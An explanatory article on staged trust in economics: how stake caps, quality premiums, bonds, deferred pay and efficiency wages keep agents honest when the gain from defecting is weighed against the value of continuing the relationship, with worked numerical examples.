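# Staged trust: keeping the stakes of each decision below the value of an ongoing relationship

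## The gain from one betrayal and the value of carrying on

Staged trust is a way of relying on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check or control. The truster keeps each delegated decision small enough that the other party would gain less from cheating than from continuing the relationship. Credit limits, probation periods and step-by-step promotion work partly this way. Economists treat staged trust as part of the theory of self-enforcing agreements, which people keep because they benefit from doing so, without a court to compel them.

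Suppose an adviser has been right on a hundred small matters, each of which her client could check afterwards. The client now wants her opinion on a much larger matter that nobody will be able to check. Her record is some reason to rely on her, but how much depends on what she stood to gain from giving a bad answer on the small matters, what she stands to gain from giving one now, and what she would lose if the client stopped coming to her.

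Adam Smith made this comparison in his lectures of 1763, which appear in AdamSmithWorks' *Part II*. He thought the Dutch kept their word better than the English, and the English better than the Scots, because of self-interest and how often they dealt with others, not because of national character. A dealer who makes twenty contracts in a day cannot gain as much by cheating on one of them as he would lose by merely appearing to cheat. Nations negotiate with one another only two or three times in a century, so their ambassadors may gain more by one fraud than they would lose through a bad reputation. Smith thought that France had had such a reputation since Louis XIV without any harm to its interests. The adviser was in the dealer's position on the hundred small matters, but on the large one she may be in the ambassador's, with more to gain from one betrayal than she would lose by it.

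Much later, *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) stated the general rule that a party leaves a self-enforcing agreement if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In a book chapter of the same name, Telser (1987) explained that no third party decides whether a violation has taken place or was wilful, and that the injured side can only end the agreement. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) traces the underlying mathematics to game theorists of the late 1950s and contrasts self-enforcement with external enforcement, where a court acts on information it can verify. A court therefore cannot act on bad advice about a matter that nobody can check.

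### The no-defection condition

The principal is the party that relies on another, the agent. In each period, the principal entrusts the agent with one decision. The stake, S, is the value at risk in that decision. The agent can act honestly or defect, which means taking a one-off gain at the principal's expense. Defecting brings her gS more than acting honestly would. This extra gain is the temptation, and g is the extra gain per unit of stake. For an adviser who could pocket everything she handles, g is 1. If she could get only a bribe of 5 for steering a decision worth 100, g is 0.05.

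The agent weighs the temptation against the continuation value, V, which is how much more the rest of the relationship is worth to her than what she would get if the principal cut her off. V is measured at the moment of the cutoff. In the simplest case, the principal always discovers a defection and cuts her off one period later, so the agent compares a gain today with a loss that begins next period. The discount factor, δ, makes the two comparable. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value to her today of one unit received next period.

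Write w for this period's ordinary pay, which she receives either way, and U for what she could earn elsewhere from next period on. Honest conduct is worth w + δ(U + V) to her. Defection is worth w + gS + δU. The terms w and δU appear on both sides and drop out, so honesty is at least as good as defection when

gS ≤ δV.

This is the no-defection condition. The largest stake that satisfies it, δV/g, is the stake cap.

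Suppose the adviser nets 10 a period from the client, beyond what her time would earn elsewhere, and δ is 0.9. The client could first cut her off next period. Valued from then, the relationship is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Discounted to today, that is 90, so if g = 1, the stake cap is 90. Betraying the client on a decision with a stake of 60 would gain her 60 and lose her 90, so she does better by being honest. With a stake of 200, she does better by betraying the client, however many smaller decisions she has handled well.

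The cap is sensitive to its inputs. If δ is 0.8 instead of 0.9, V falls to 50 and the cap to 40. With δ back at 0.9, suppose a rival client offers her 6 a period more than she could previously have earned elsewhere. The relationship then nets her only 4 a period, and the cap falls to 36, although nothing about her work for the first client has changed. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, points out that poor results sometimes follow good effort, so a principal who ends the relationship after every poor result will dismiss some agents who did nothing wrong. Such harshness weakens the threat of dismissal, because it leaves the honest agent with less to lose. If the client wrongly dismisses an honest adviser in one period out of twenty, her future with him is worth about 69 instead of 100, and the cap falls from 90 to about 59.

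The principal also has to be willing to carry out the threat to leave. After a defection, both sides might do better by making up and carrying on, and an agent who expects forgiveness does not expect to lose V. MacLeod treats this as a basic difficulty of self-enforcing contracts. One remedy in the literature he reviews is to set the terms so that the injured side does equally well by staying or leaving. The principal may also be tempted to break his word. In MacLeod's model, the buyer may promise a bonus for good work and the seller a payment for bad work, and these promises are credible only if the two amounts add up to no more than the discounted value of all future gains from the trade. The part of that value needed to keep the principal to his word cannot also be used to keep the agent honest.

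A known end date does more damage. In the last period V, the value of carrying on, is zero, and so is the stake cap. A principal who will entrust nothing in that period has no reason to pay for it, so the period before it has no future value either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. However, MacLeod reports that subjects in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which each player does best in any single round by cheating, consistently cooperate at the start and begin to defect near the end. He defends the assumption of an endless horizon as a convenient shortcut for relationships that seem almost indefinite to the people in them. That seems fair for an adviser in mid-career, but much less so for one who has privately decided to retire.

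The principal rarely knows V exactly. Halac (2012) starts from the standard result that the value of a relationship limits what the parties can credibly promise each other, and studies what happens when they have incomplete information about that value. A client who overestimates how much his adviser wants to keep him will set the stake cap too high. The cap also has to be lower if a defection might never be discovered, since the agent then expects to lose less than δV.

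### When a lower stake changes nothing

Whether it helps a worried principal to hand over less depends on how the agent's future income is tied to the stake. In the example, the adviser earned 10 a period whatever she handled. Suppose instead that she earns a fee of 10 percent of the stake, with g = 1 and δ = 0.9 as before. At a constant stake of 100, her fee is 10 and her discounted future income is worth 90, which is less than the temptation of 100, so she defects. If the client permanently cuts every stake to 10, her fee falls to 1, her discounted future income to 9 and the temptation to 10, so she still defects.

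*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) sets out the general case. In each period a principal chooses a level of trust α between 0 and 1, and the agent then cooperates or betrays. An agent who cooperates earns αΔ, where Δ is the length of the period, and the game continues. An agent who betrays takes αx, and the game ends. If the level of trust is constant, cooperation requires αx ≤ αΔ/(1 − δ). The α cancels, leaving x ≤ Δ/(1 − δ), so whether the agent cooperates depends on her gain from betrayal and her patience, but not on the size of the stake. For the adviser on commission, the same algebra gives g ≤ δf/(1 − δ), where f is the fee per unit of stake. The right-hand side is 0.9 at a fee of 10 percent and 1.08 at 12 percent, so she defects at every constant stake under the lower fee and is honest at every constant stake under the higher one.

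When stakes vary, Hua and Watson's condition for period k is α<sub>k</sub>x ≤ α<sub>k</sub>Δ + δv<sub>k+1</sub>, where v<sub>k+1</sub> is what the agent can expect from the next period onward. Today's level affects the temptation, but the value of the future depends only on later levels, so the level doesn't cancel out as it does when stakes are constant. If the adviser earns her 12 percent on routine stakes of 100, her discounted future is worth 108. She could then gain 300 by betraying on a single decision with a stake of 300, and capping exceptional decisions at 108 would keep that gain from exceeding the value of her future. The risk depends on the size of a decision relative to the stream that follows it, so a stake of 300 would be harmless if stakes of 300 were going to be routine from then on.

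Cartels appear to apply such a cap themselves. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, considered N firms that tacitly keep their prices high. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market for one period and earns about N times its usual share, so its temptation is N − 1 times its current profit. Its punishment is the loss of all later cartel profits. Demand varies independently from one period to the next, so a boom raises the temptation without changing the punishment. With four firms that each expect to earn 10 a period on average, and δ = 0.9, the punishment is 90 and each firm can safely earn up to 30. If a boom would let each of them earn 40, the temptation is 120. The cartel does best to lower its price until each firm earns only 30, giving up some profit today so that no firm gains by undercutting.

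Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in cement prices, which moved against the business cycle, and in price wars among railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which occurred when demand was high. These patterns do not directly show what the firms were considering, and Rotemberg and Saloner concede that one can also build models in which recessions cause price wars. The prediction also depends on booms being temporary. If high demand today meant high demand for years, the punishment would grow along with the temptation, and the cartel would have less reason to cut its price.

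### Deterring a defection and surviving one

So far, the purpose of a cap has been to deter betrayal by keeping the stake low enough that the agent prefers honesty. Even when a cap doesn't deter, it can limit loss by keeping the stake low enough that the principal survives a defection. In the commission example, cutting every stake from 100 to 10 did not change the adviser's decision, but it reduced the client's possible loss by nine-tenths.

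In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, issued a loss-limiting cap on large exposures that came into force in January 2019. Its stated purpose, in the text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is to keep a bank's loss from the sudden failure of one counterparty small enough not to endanger the bank's solvency. Dodd Frank Update's *Basel Committee finalizes ‘large exposure’ banking standard* (2014) gives the general limit as 25 percent of Tier 1 capital, the bank's core cushion against losses. The limit does not depend on whether the borrower is honest or values the bank's future business, and an honest bankruptcy would cost the bank as much as a fraud. The FSI's *Large exposures standard* (2022) explains that the rule also covers groups of connected counterparties, because a bank that spreads its lending over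 several borrowers gains little safety if they all fail together.

Deterring betrayal and limiting losses require different limits on the stake, because deterrence depends on the agent's temptation and her future, while loss limitation depends on the principal's reserves. A client who could survive a loss of up to 40 should stake no more than 40, even though the adviser in the basic example would be honest up to 90. If he could survive a loss of 500, he should still stake no more than 90 if he wants honest advice. An adviser who is about to retire and doesn't care about her reputation has a V of zero, so she would betray a client at any positive stake, but a client who stakes only 40 would survive the loss.

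Deterrence alone can also permit very large stakes. The adviser who could collect only a bribe of 5 on a decision worth 100 has a stake cap of 90/0.05 = 1,800. The client could lose a great deal if he has misjudged her, even though she has little to gain from betraying him.

### A tempted agent and a hidden type

The condition gS ≤ δV assumes that the principal knows the agent's motives. He knows what she could gain and what she would lose, so the only question is whether he has arranged things so that honesty is in her interest. Often, however, he is unsure what sort of agent he is dealing with. Economists use the term "hidden type" for a lasting fact about the agent's motives that the principal cannot see.

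MacLeod distinguishes two kinds of reputation. An agent has a reputation for performance when others expect her to deliver because she would lose their business if she did not. She has a reputation for integrity when they believe she may be someone who keeps agreements regardless. MacLeod describes a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues in which a small chance that a player has integrity sustains cooperation through most of a long game with a known end, because players without integrity do better by imitating those who have it until late in the game. He cautions that the details of the outcome in such models depend on the assumed mix of types, which is hard to measure in practice.

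In Hua and Watson's version, the agent's hidden type is x, her gain from betrayal. They call an agent good if x is at most Δ/(1 − δ) and bad if it is higher. "Good" here means only that steady cooperation is worth at least as much to her as betrayal. A bad agent will betray sooner or later whatever is done by the principal, who can influence only when that happens and how much is at stake at the time.

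The client with the large question can learn a lot or nothing from the adviser's record, depending on which of these problems he has. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she is trustworthy or not. If an untrustworthy adviser would have cheated on each small matter one time in ten, her chance of getting through a hundred of them cleanly is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000, so he can practically rule out that she is untrustworthy. But if an untrustworthy adviser would have behaved perfectly on every small matter in the hope of a large one, the odds are still even after a hundred good answers. This can happen in the models in *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), where an agent sometimes benefits from exploiting a good reputation.

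If instead the client knows that her motives are those of the basic example, he learns nothing from the record. With those motives, she would be honest a hundred times at stakes below 90 and still defect at 200, and handling more small matters well would not change that. To get honest advice on the large matter, the client has to reduce what she could gain by defecting or give her more to lose.

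## Paying a premium that only honest sellers keep

A client who wants to entrust his adviser with more can give her more to lose by paying her above the going rate. Adam Smith observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, quote that passage and build on it a theory of sellers whose goods buyers cannot judge before they buy. They leave out the courts, assume that managers place no value on honesty, and let customers warn one another at no cost. A seller who cheats one customer therefore loses all of them in the next period.

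Even so, the threat fails at an ordinary competitive price. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest seller makes no profit and loses nothing when her customers leave. She gains by making a cheap version and selling it at the full price. Buyers foresee this and offer only what the cheap version is worth, so the good version disappears from the market even if they would have covered its cost. To bring it back, buyers have to pay enough above cost for honest sellers to earn a steady profit that a cheat would forfeit. Klein and Leffler liken this extra, the quality premium, to "protection money".

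### The lowest price that keeps a seller honest

In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) and the 1980 working paper behind it, Shapiro calculated how large the premium has to be. A seller supplies one unit per period at price P. Good quality costs her c<sub>H</sub> and poor quality costs c<sub>L</sub>. Buyers discover the quality one period after they buy. The interest rate per period is r, so δ = 1/(1 + r).

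If she is honest for good, she earns P − c<sub>H</sub> now and in every later period, which is worth (P − c<sub>H</sub>)(1 + r)/r today. If she cuts quality, she earns P − c<sub>L</sub> once and then nothing. Honesty is at least as good when

(P − c<sub>H</sub>)(1 + r)/r ≥ P − c<sub>L</sub>,

and multiplying by r and collecting terms gives

P ≥ c<sub>H</sub> + r(c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>L</sub>).

Suppose good quality costs 10 to produce, poor quality costs 6, and the interest rate r is 0.1 per period. The lowest quality-assuring price is then 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 10.4. At that price, an honest seller earns 0.4 a period, which has a present value of 4.4, and a seller who cheats earns 10.4 − 6 = 4.4 once. At a price of 10.3, honesty is worth 3.3 and cheating is worth 4.3, so the seller cheats.

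This is the no-defection condition again. The temptation is the 4 the seller saves by making the poor version, and her future premiums, discounted to today, are worth 0.4/0.1 = 4. Here, though, the buyer has created the continuation value himself by overpaying.

The premium depends on how bad a product the seller could pass off as a good one. If inspectors blocked the sale of anything that cost less than 8 to make, the temptation would fall to 2 and the price to 10.2. Shapiro uses this to defend minimum quality standards, although the standards remove cheap products that some people would have preferred. Klein and Leffler similarly argue that the more buyers can check before they pay, the smaller the premium needs to be.

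The formula also assumes that a cheat sells no more than an honest seller would. If she could sell two poor units in her last period instead of one, the price would have to be about 10.9, or about 13.3 if she could sell five. At eleven units no price works, because raising the price adds as much to the gain from cheating as to the value of staying honest. Klein and Leffler think this rarely happens with ordinary goods. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a cheat would have to increase her output by more than twenty times her honest sales. Their exception is money, which costs almost nothing to print and is generally supplied by governments rather than profit-seeking firms.

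### Where the profit goes

A steady profit of 0.4 a unit gives newcomers a reason to undercut the established sellers, but one who asks 10.2 finds no customers, because buyers can work out that a seller at that price would do better by cutting quality. Klein and Leffler argue that since the price can't fall, sellers compete by spending on things that would be worthless to them outside the business, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop, until the spending has absorbed the profit. A seller would spend 4 for each unit she sells per period, and the premium of 0.4 would be an ordinary 10 percent return on that outlay. She would make no exceptional profit overall, but she would still lose an asset worth 4 if her customers left.

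Klein and Leffler compare such assets to collateral. They acknowledge that the seller cannot recover the money whether or not she cheats. The prospect of future premiums restrains her, and those premiums give the sign its value. Equipment that she could not resell has the same effect. If 0.1 of her cost of 10 is the return on such equipment, she loses that too when customers leave, and a price of 10.3 is enough to keep her honest. With enough unsaleable equipment, buyers need not pay any premium over full cost.

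In Shapiro's account, the premium repays what a newcomer loses while she builds a name. Buyers will pay a stranger only 6, the cost of the poor version, because at a higher price cheats would arrive, sell one bad unit each and leave. An honest newcomer therefore loses 4 on her first unit, which costs her 10 and sells for 6. From then on she earns 0.4 a period, and that stream of earnings is worth exactly 4. If the price were above 10.4, more newcomers would enter, so free entry keeps the price from rising above the level needed to keep sellers honest.

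Buyers do better in Shapiro's market than in Klein and Leffler's. A customer who stays with a newcomer from the start gets a discount of 4 and then pays premiums worth 4, so over time he pays only the cost of good quality. Klein and Leffler's customers get the use of a sign or a carpet, which may be worth much less to them than it cost. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, describe a worse case for buyers. They point out that spending on signs and carpets doesn't follow from Klein and Leffler's basic model. If buyers already know every seller's costs, they learn nothing from a sign, and no seller gains by putting one up. Established sellers keep the profit, because buyers expect good quality from them and not from newcomers. The cost of a premium to a principal therefore depends on what the agent had to give up to obtain it.

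The evidence these works offer on actual markets is thin. Klein and Leffler note that unbranded products had 7 percent of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1 percent of the market for children's aspirin, and infer that parents pay for assurance where a bad product would do more harm. This fits the theory and shows what parents were willing to pay for, but it does not show that the premium kept the makers honest. MacLeod reports that an early study of online auctions, where buyers rate sellers publicly, found little relation between a seller's reputation and her prices, and that a later one found some.

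### Slow and uncertain discovery

A seller whose customers take longer to notice poor quality can cheat for longer before she loses anything. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, had already argued that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. The 1980 working paper gives the effect on the price. If buyers discover quality after n periods, the lowest quality-assuring price is

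P = c<sub>H</sub> + [(1 + r)<sup>n</sup> − 1](c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>L</sub>).

A seller who cheats saves 4 in each of the n periods and loses her premium only afterwards, when each unit of it is worth less to her today. With the same costs and interest rate as before, the price is 10.4 for a delay of one period, about 12.4 for five and about 16.4 for ten. Infrequent purchases have the same effect. A customer who buys once every ten periods, and learns the quality only by the next purchase, has to pay about 16.4 each time.

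Some defections go unnoticed. If buyers discover each defection with probability p after one period, and otherwise never, a seller who defects expects to lose only p times the value of her future premiums. The premium then has to be r(c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>L</sub>)/p. It is 0.8 when buyers notice half of all defections and 4 when they notice one in ten, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

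Sellers can shorten the delay by pooling their reputations. Klein and Leffler cite franchise chains, whose customers treat a bad meal at one branch as a reason to avoid the others. A traveller who visits each branch once a year may use the chain every week, so the chain can assure quality at a lower price than its branches could as separate businesses. This works only if customers punish the whole chain for one branch's bad meal.

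### When buyers do not know the seller's costs

A price of 10.4 reassures a buyer only if he knows that good quality costs the seller 10. Suppose it costs another seller 11, and either seller can make the poor version for 6. The high-cost seller would need 11.5 to stay honest. At 10.4 she loses money on every good unit and does better by selling bad ones. The buyer sees the same price from both and cannot tell whether it contains a premium. He could keep both honest by paying everyone 11.5, but he would pay the low-cost seller 1.1 more than she needs to stay honest.

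Klein and Leffler suggest that buyers look at how much money sellers have visibly spent and cannot recover, because only a seller who expects large future profits can afford to sink a lot of money into her brand name. On this view, buyers can learn something from an advertisement that contains no information about the product, because it was obviously expensive. Klein and Leffler use this idea to explain celebrity endorsements and why a firm might want the public to know how much it paid the celebrity. They add that a firm can fake such spending, for instance by buying a local slot on a national programme and presenting it as a national one.

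Rasmusen and Perri worked out when the signal is reliable. At a price of 10.4, a high-cost seller who planned to sell one bad unit and disappear would make 4.4. If buyers trust only sellers who have visibly sunk 4.4 on entry, she gains nothing by entering. An honest low-cost seller would break even, since her premiums are also worth 4.4. If the bad unit cost the high-cost seller 7 to make, an outlay of 3.4 would keep her out and leave the honest seller a profit of 1.

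The signal fails if the worse producer can make the poor version for less than the better producer can. If she could make it for 5, deterring her would take an outlay of 5.4, which is more than an honest seller could ever earn back. The signal also depends on what buyers believe. The same model has equilibria in which buyers ignore the spending, and one in which they expect poor quality from everyone, so no seller enters and buyers never see evidence against their belief. Visible spending therefore helps with the problem of unknown costs only where buyers understand the signal and honest sellers could make the poor version at least as cheaply as dishonest ones.

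### Bonuses and warranties instead of a high price

MacLeod objects for a different reason, which applies even when the buyer knows every cost. He argues that a fixed high price, backed by the buyer's threat to leave, is rarely the most efficient informal contract. Good work sometimes turns out badly, so buyers end many relationships with honest sellers. He prefers that the seller promise a refund for bad results or the buyer promise a bonus for good ones, with either side leaving only if the other refuses to pay.

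Suppose 5 percent of honestly made units fail and all poorly made units do. If buyers leave after any failure, an honest seller expects to keep each customer for only about twenty periods, and the price has to rise from 10.4 to about 10.63 to make honesty worthwhile. If she instead promises to refund about 4.6 whenever a unit fails, the price is still about 10.63, but the average refund is worth about 0.21 a unit to the buyer today. This brings his net cost to about 10.42, and he never has to leave an honest seller.

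The fixed price performs worst where success is rare even for good workers, as in research. If the buyer leaves after the first period without a discovery, he will leave almost at once however hard the researcher works, so she has little future income to protect. MacLeod shows that her incentive to do good work vanishes as the periods become shorter. He recommends a bonus for success in such work.

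Wu and Roe, in *Discretionary Latitude and Relational Contracting*, ran economic experiments comparing such arrangements, from Klein and Leffler's fixed price to agreements with no outside enforcement. They found that when a complete contract was impossible, leaving more terms unenforceable could make trade more efficient. Their explanation, which supports MacLeod, is that looser terms gave people more ways to reward and punish each other.

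However, refunds and bonuses require both sides to agree on whether the work was good. If only the buyer can judge, he can collect a refund or avoid paying a bonus by calling good work bad. MacLeod concedes that a fixed price removes this incentive, because the buyer pays the same whatever he reports. If the price is also high enough to leave him no better off staying than leaving, he has no reason to lie about why he left. MacLeod reports that Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found this arrangement as good as any other for a wide class of such cases. A discretionary bonus can do equally well, but only if the seller is indifferent between staying and leaving, and would leave if she didn't receive it. Some honest relationships still end under either arrangement. Where success is rare, the buyer should judge several periods' work together and tell the seller his verdict before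 he decides whether to leave.

The objection is therefore strongest for goods such as washing machines, whose failures are obvious to both buyer and seller. It is much weaker for professional advice, where the client's opinion may be the only measure of quality.

### Raising V or lowering the stake

If an agent would defect at the current stake, the principal can pay a premium instead of lowering the stake. In the earlier example, the adviser netted 10 a period, δ was 0.9, g was 1 and the stake cap was 90. If her client wants to entrust her with decisions of 200, he has to raise her net income by about 12.2 a period, to about 22.2, because 22.2 × 9 ≈ 200. In general, each extra unit of stake cap costs the principal g(1 − δ)/δ every period, including periods with no large decision.

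Whether the premium is worth paying depends mainly on how often the large decisions arise. If there is one in every period, the same 12.2 protects all of them, and the client should pay it if entrusting her with 200 instead of 90 benefits him by more than 12.2 each time. Otherwise, he should keep to stakes of 90. In Klein and Leffler's market, buyers likewise settle for the poor version when the premium would cost them more than good quality is worth.

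If there is only one large decision, the premium is a bad bargain. To keep her honest, the client has to promise her later payments worth an extra 110 today, the full amount by which the temptation exceeds what she already stands to lose. Once the decision is made, he has no reason to keep paying, and if she expects him to stop, the promise will not keep her honest.

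## Bonds, deferred pay and probation

Promised pay cannot protect a single large decision if the adviser expects the client to stop paying afterwards. She could instead post a bond, which is money of her own that she deposits with the client before she decides. With a stake of 200, betrayal would gain her 200 and cost her a future worth 90. If she first posts a bond of 110, which the client will return with interest next period unless he discovers a betrayal, she would lose both the bond and the future by betraying him. That loss totals 200, so she does at least as well by being honest. The client earns the interest while he holds the bond, so it costs him nothing.

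The general no-defection condition, gS ≤ pδ<sup>T</sup>(V + B), determines how large the bond B must be. Here p is the chance that the client discovers a betrayal, and T is the number of periods until he does. If he discovers only half of all betrayals, the adviser needs 400 at risk for her expected loss to reach 200, so the required bond rises from 110 to 310.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that officials post bonds, which they would forfeit if caught taking bribes. Suppose an official could take a bribe of 1,000 and has a one in ten chance of being caught. If she could earn the same salary elsewhere after being dismissed, only the bond would deter her. A bond of 1,000 would be too small, because her expected loss would be only 100. The bond has to be at least 1,000/0.1 = 10,000, the bribe divided by the chance of detection.

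She pays the 10,000 when she takes the job. At an interest rate of 5 percent, she then receives 500 a year on top of her salary, and she gets the 10,000 back when she retires. The payments still to come are always worth the 10,000 she paid in, whether she has thirty years left or one, so she always has the same amount to lose. Because she finances her own incentive, the taxpayer pays no more over her career than an ordinary salary, whereas buyers have to finance the premium that keeps a seller honest. If a promotion exposed her to bribes of 3,000 with the same chance of detection, she would need a bond of 30,000.

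### The last decision

Returning the bond at retirement gives the adviser a reason to stay honest in her last period, which a steady premium does not. Suppose the client pays her 10 a period more than she could earn elsewhere, the stake is always 60, and both know which period is the last. In that period, she has nothing to lose and gains 60 by betraying him. In the period before, betrayal would also gain her 60, but staying honest and betraying him in the last period is worth 0.9 × (10 + 60) = 63. Waiting is better in every earlier period too, so she stays honest until the last decision. If the client foresees this, however, he will withhold that decision and the pay for it. The period before then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier period in turn.

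A pension prevents this. Suppose the client will owe her about 67 one period after the last decision, provided he has found no betrayal. When she makes that decision, the pension is worth 60 to her, as much as she could gain by betraying him, and in every earlier period she has at least that much to lose. The client therefore has no reason to withhold the last decision. He has to hold the money until a betrayal would have come to light, so a pension payable on her final day would not protect her final decision. If detection would take five periods, the pension has to be about 102 to be worth 60 to her when she decides.

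She also has to believe that the client will pay someone from whom he needs nothing more. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) assumes endless lives to avoid the last-period problem, but cites Bull (1987) on workers with finite careers. Such workers can rely on a firm if each generation of employees passes enough news of its conduct to the next, because a firm that cheated its retirees would then lose the trust of its younger staff. A client who is about to retire doesn't face this loss, because he has no younger staff.

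### Pay that rises with service

In articles of 1979 and 1981, Edward Lazear described how deferred pay can serve as a bond without workers having to put up money. The employer pays them less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later. A worker fired for cheating loses the high pay of later years. Lazear used this to explain mandatory retirement. An older worker on high pay would like to stay on after the employer has paid back what he withheld, so they must agree on an end date in advance.

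Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, liken the unpaid wages to a trust fund that the worker loses if the employer catches her shirking. They object to relying on deferred pay alone because the fund starts out empty. Suppose she could earn 100 a year elsewhere, shirking is worth 20 a year to her, and the employer catches shirkers at a rate of 0.2 a year. She does better by shirking until she has at least 20/0.2 = 100 to lose. The fund would take a year to reach 100 even if the employer held back all her pay, and ten years if the employer held back a tenth.

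The employer could instead credit her with a premium of 100 on her first day. In the simplest version of the model, without interest, he would pay 4,100 over a forty-year career and get forty years of honest work, at 102.5 a year. Without the premium, he would pay 4,000 for thirty-nine years of honest work, or about 102.6 a year. The premium saves him little here, but it saves more when shirking is hard to detect. At a detection rate of 0.02 a year, she needs 1,000 at risk, and a year of honest work costs 125 with the premium and about 133 without it.

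The result can reverse if recruits produce little at first, because the employer then loses little while the fund builds up. Akerlof and Katz reply that recruits may become productive only by working properly. Early shirking would then delay their progress, and the premium would again be cheaper.

They also suggest that the employer start recruits in jobs that are easy to monitor and move them to more responsible ones as their funds grow. If there are enough productive jobs that cost nothing to monitor, he needs no premium. He can also monitor established workers less. In the example, a worker with 100 at risk stays honest at a detection rate of 0.2 a year, and one with 500 at risk does so at 0.04.

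Workers who are more impatient than their employer do not want to wait until retirement for all their pay. The employer's cheapest contract with them combines a steady premium with a final payment. If the worker in the example discounts the future at 10 percent a year, she gets 110 a year, including a premium of 10, and another 100 when she retires. These extra payments resemble the interest and returned bond that Becker and Stigler's official receives, except that this worker never put in the 100. If the employer had an even chance of catching a shirker within a month, the yearly premium would fall from 10 to 0.24 and the final payment from 100 to 2.4.

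### High wages and the threat of dismissal

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, studied employers who use neither bonds nor deferred pay and can only dismiss the shirkers they catch. A worker does her job properly if her wage, w, satisfies the no-shirking condition

w ≥ rV<sub>U</sub> + e + (r + b)e/q.

V<sub>U</sub> is the lifetime value to her of being unemployed, and rV<sub>U</sub>, where r is the interest rate, is the yearly income that would be worth the same. The yearly pay that would just make up for the effort of working properly, which she avoids by shirking, is e. The wage has to cover both amounts for the job to be worth doing honestly at all. The last term, the premium that deters shirking, depends on the detection rate, q, and on b, the rate at which jobs end for unrelated reasons such as relocation.

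Suppose rV<sub>U</sub> is 40, e is 10, r is 0.05 and b is 0.15. If q is 0.5 a year, so that a persistent shirker lasts two years on average, the premium is 0.2 × 10/0.5 = 4 and the wage must be at least 54. If q is 0.1, the premium is 20 and the wage must be at least 70. The premium rises with the interest rate, because the worker gives less weight to a future loss, and with b, because she is more likely to lose the job anyway.

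At the lowest wage that keeps her honest, the job is worth e/q more to her than unemployment, again the gain divided by the chance of detection. In the first case this is 20. Becker and Stigler's official would have to post a bond of that amount, whereas this worker receives it from her employer in higher wages.

V<sub>U</sub> depends on how quickly a dismissed worker finds another job. If she could find an equally good one at once, no wage would keep her honest. When every employer raises wages to deter shirking, no job is better than the others, but employers hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that some unemployed people would gladly accept the going wage or less. Employers turn them down because at a lower wage they would have too little to lose by shirking. With the same numbers and q at 0.5, the wage must exceed the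 unemployment benefit plus the cost of effort by 31 when 10 percent of workers are unemployed, and by 61 when 5 percent are.

All workers in this model are alike, so the next employer learns nothing bad about a worker from her dismissal. If dismissal did damage her reputation, she would have more to lose and employers could keep her honest at a lower premium. Shapiro and Stiglitz expect their argument to apply best to lower-paid jobs, where employers pay less attention to a worker's history.

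### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) show in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* that an employer who could demand a bond of any size would do best to pay the going wage, spend nothing on monitoring and set the bond high enough to deter crime at whatever chance of detection remained. Actual employers do monitor their workers. In 1983, about 7 percent of American workers in private non-farm jobs were supervisors or inspectors. Firms typically look at every expense claim, when they could check a few and punish cheats severely.

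One explanation is that workers can't afford the bonds. Shapiro and Stiglitz add that a loan would not help a worker who could escape repayment through bankruptcy, because she would not be risking her own money. But Dickens and colleagues point out that most workers have some savings and could put up a small bond, or at least work unpaid at first, yet employers rarely ask for either.

The employer may also be tempted to seize the bond by accusing an honest worker of shirking, and outsiders can seldom tell who is right. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that deferred pay creates the same temptation, since the employer can dismiss a worker just before her high-wage years begin. Giving forfeited bonds to charity, as baseball teams do with players' fines, removes only part of the problem, because the employer could still threaten a worker with forfeiture unless she accepted lower pay or worse conditions.

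Workers should be more willing to trust an employer with a bond if it has a good reputation. Akerlof and Katz think that most firms that depend on repeat business care about their reputations. They cite a study in which 75 percent of pensioners received at least one pension increase between 1973 and 1979, although many of the firms had no legal duty to pay it. Dickens and colleagues doubt that workers' fear of seizure usually limits bonds. If it did, large, well-known firms should be able to obtain larger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, but they pay higher wages.

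Dickens and colleagues put more weight on law and morale. American and English courts refuse to enforce contract penalties that exceed the harm done. But when detection is unlikely, a bond has to be far larger than the gain from one offence, and often larger than the harm. Courts do not usually regard dismissal as a penalty, so an employer can take away a well-paid job even when the law would not let him keep a deposit of equal value. Demanding a bond also shows distrust, which may offend people who would have worked honestly without one. Dickens and colleagues suspect that such reactions limit the use of bonds more than anything else.

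### Whether bonds make high wages unnecessary

In a 1985 comment on Shapiro and Stiglitz, Lorne Carmichael argued that high wages need not leave anyone involuntarily unemployed. If a job is worth more than being out of work, applicants will compete by offering to pay for it. The price rises until the last person hired is indifferent between having the job and not having it. Workers' limited savings may keep the payments small, but Carmichael argued that this does not stop the competition. An employer could then charge workers at the start for the value of the premium it pays them during the job.

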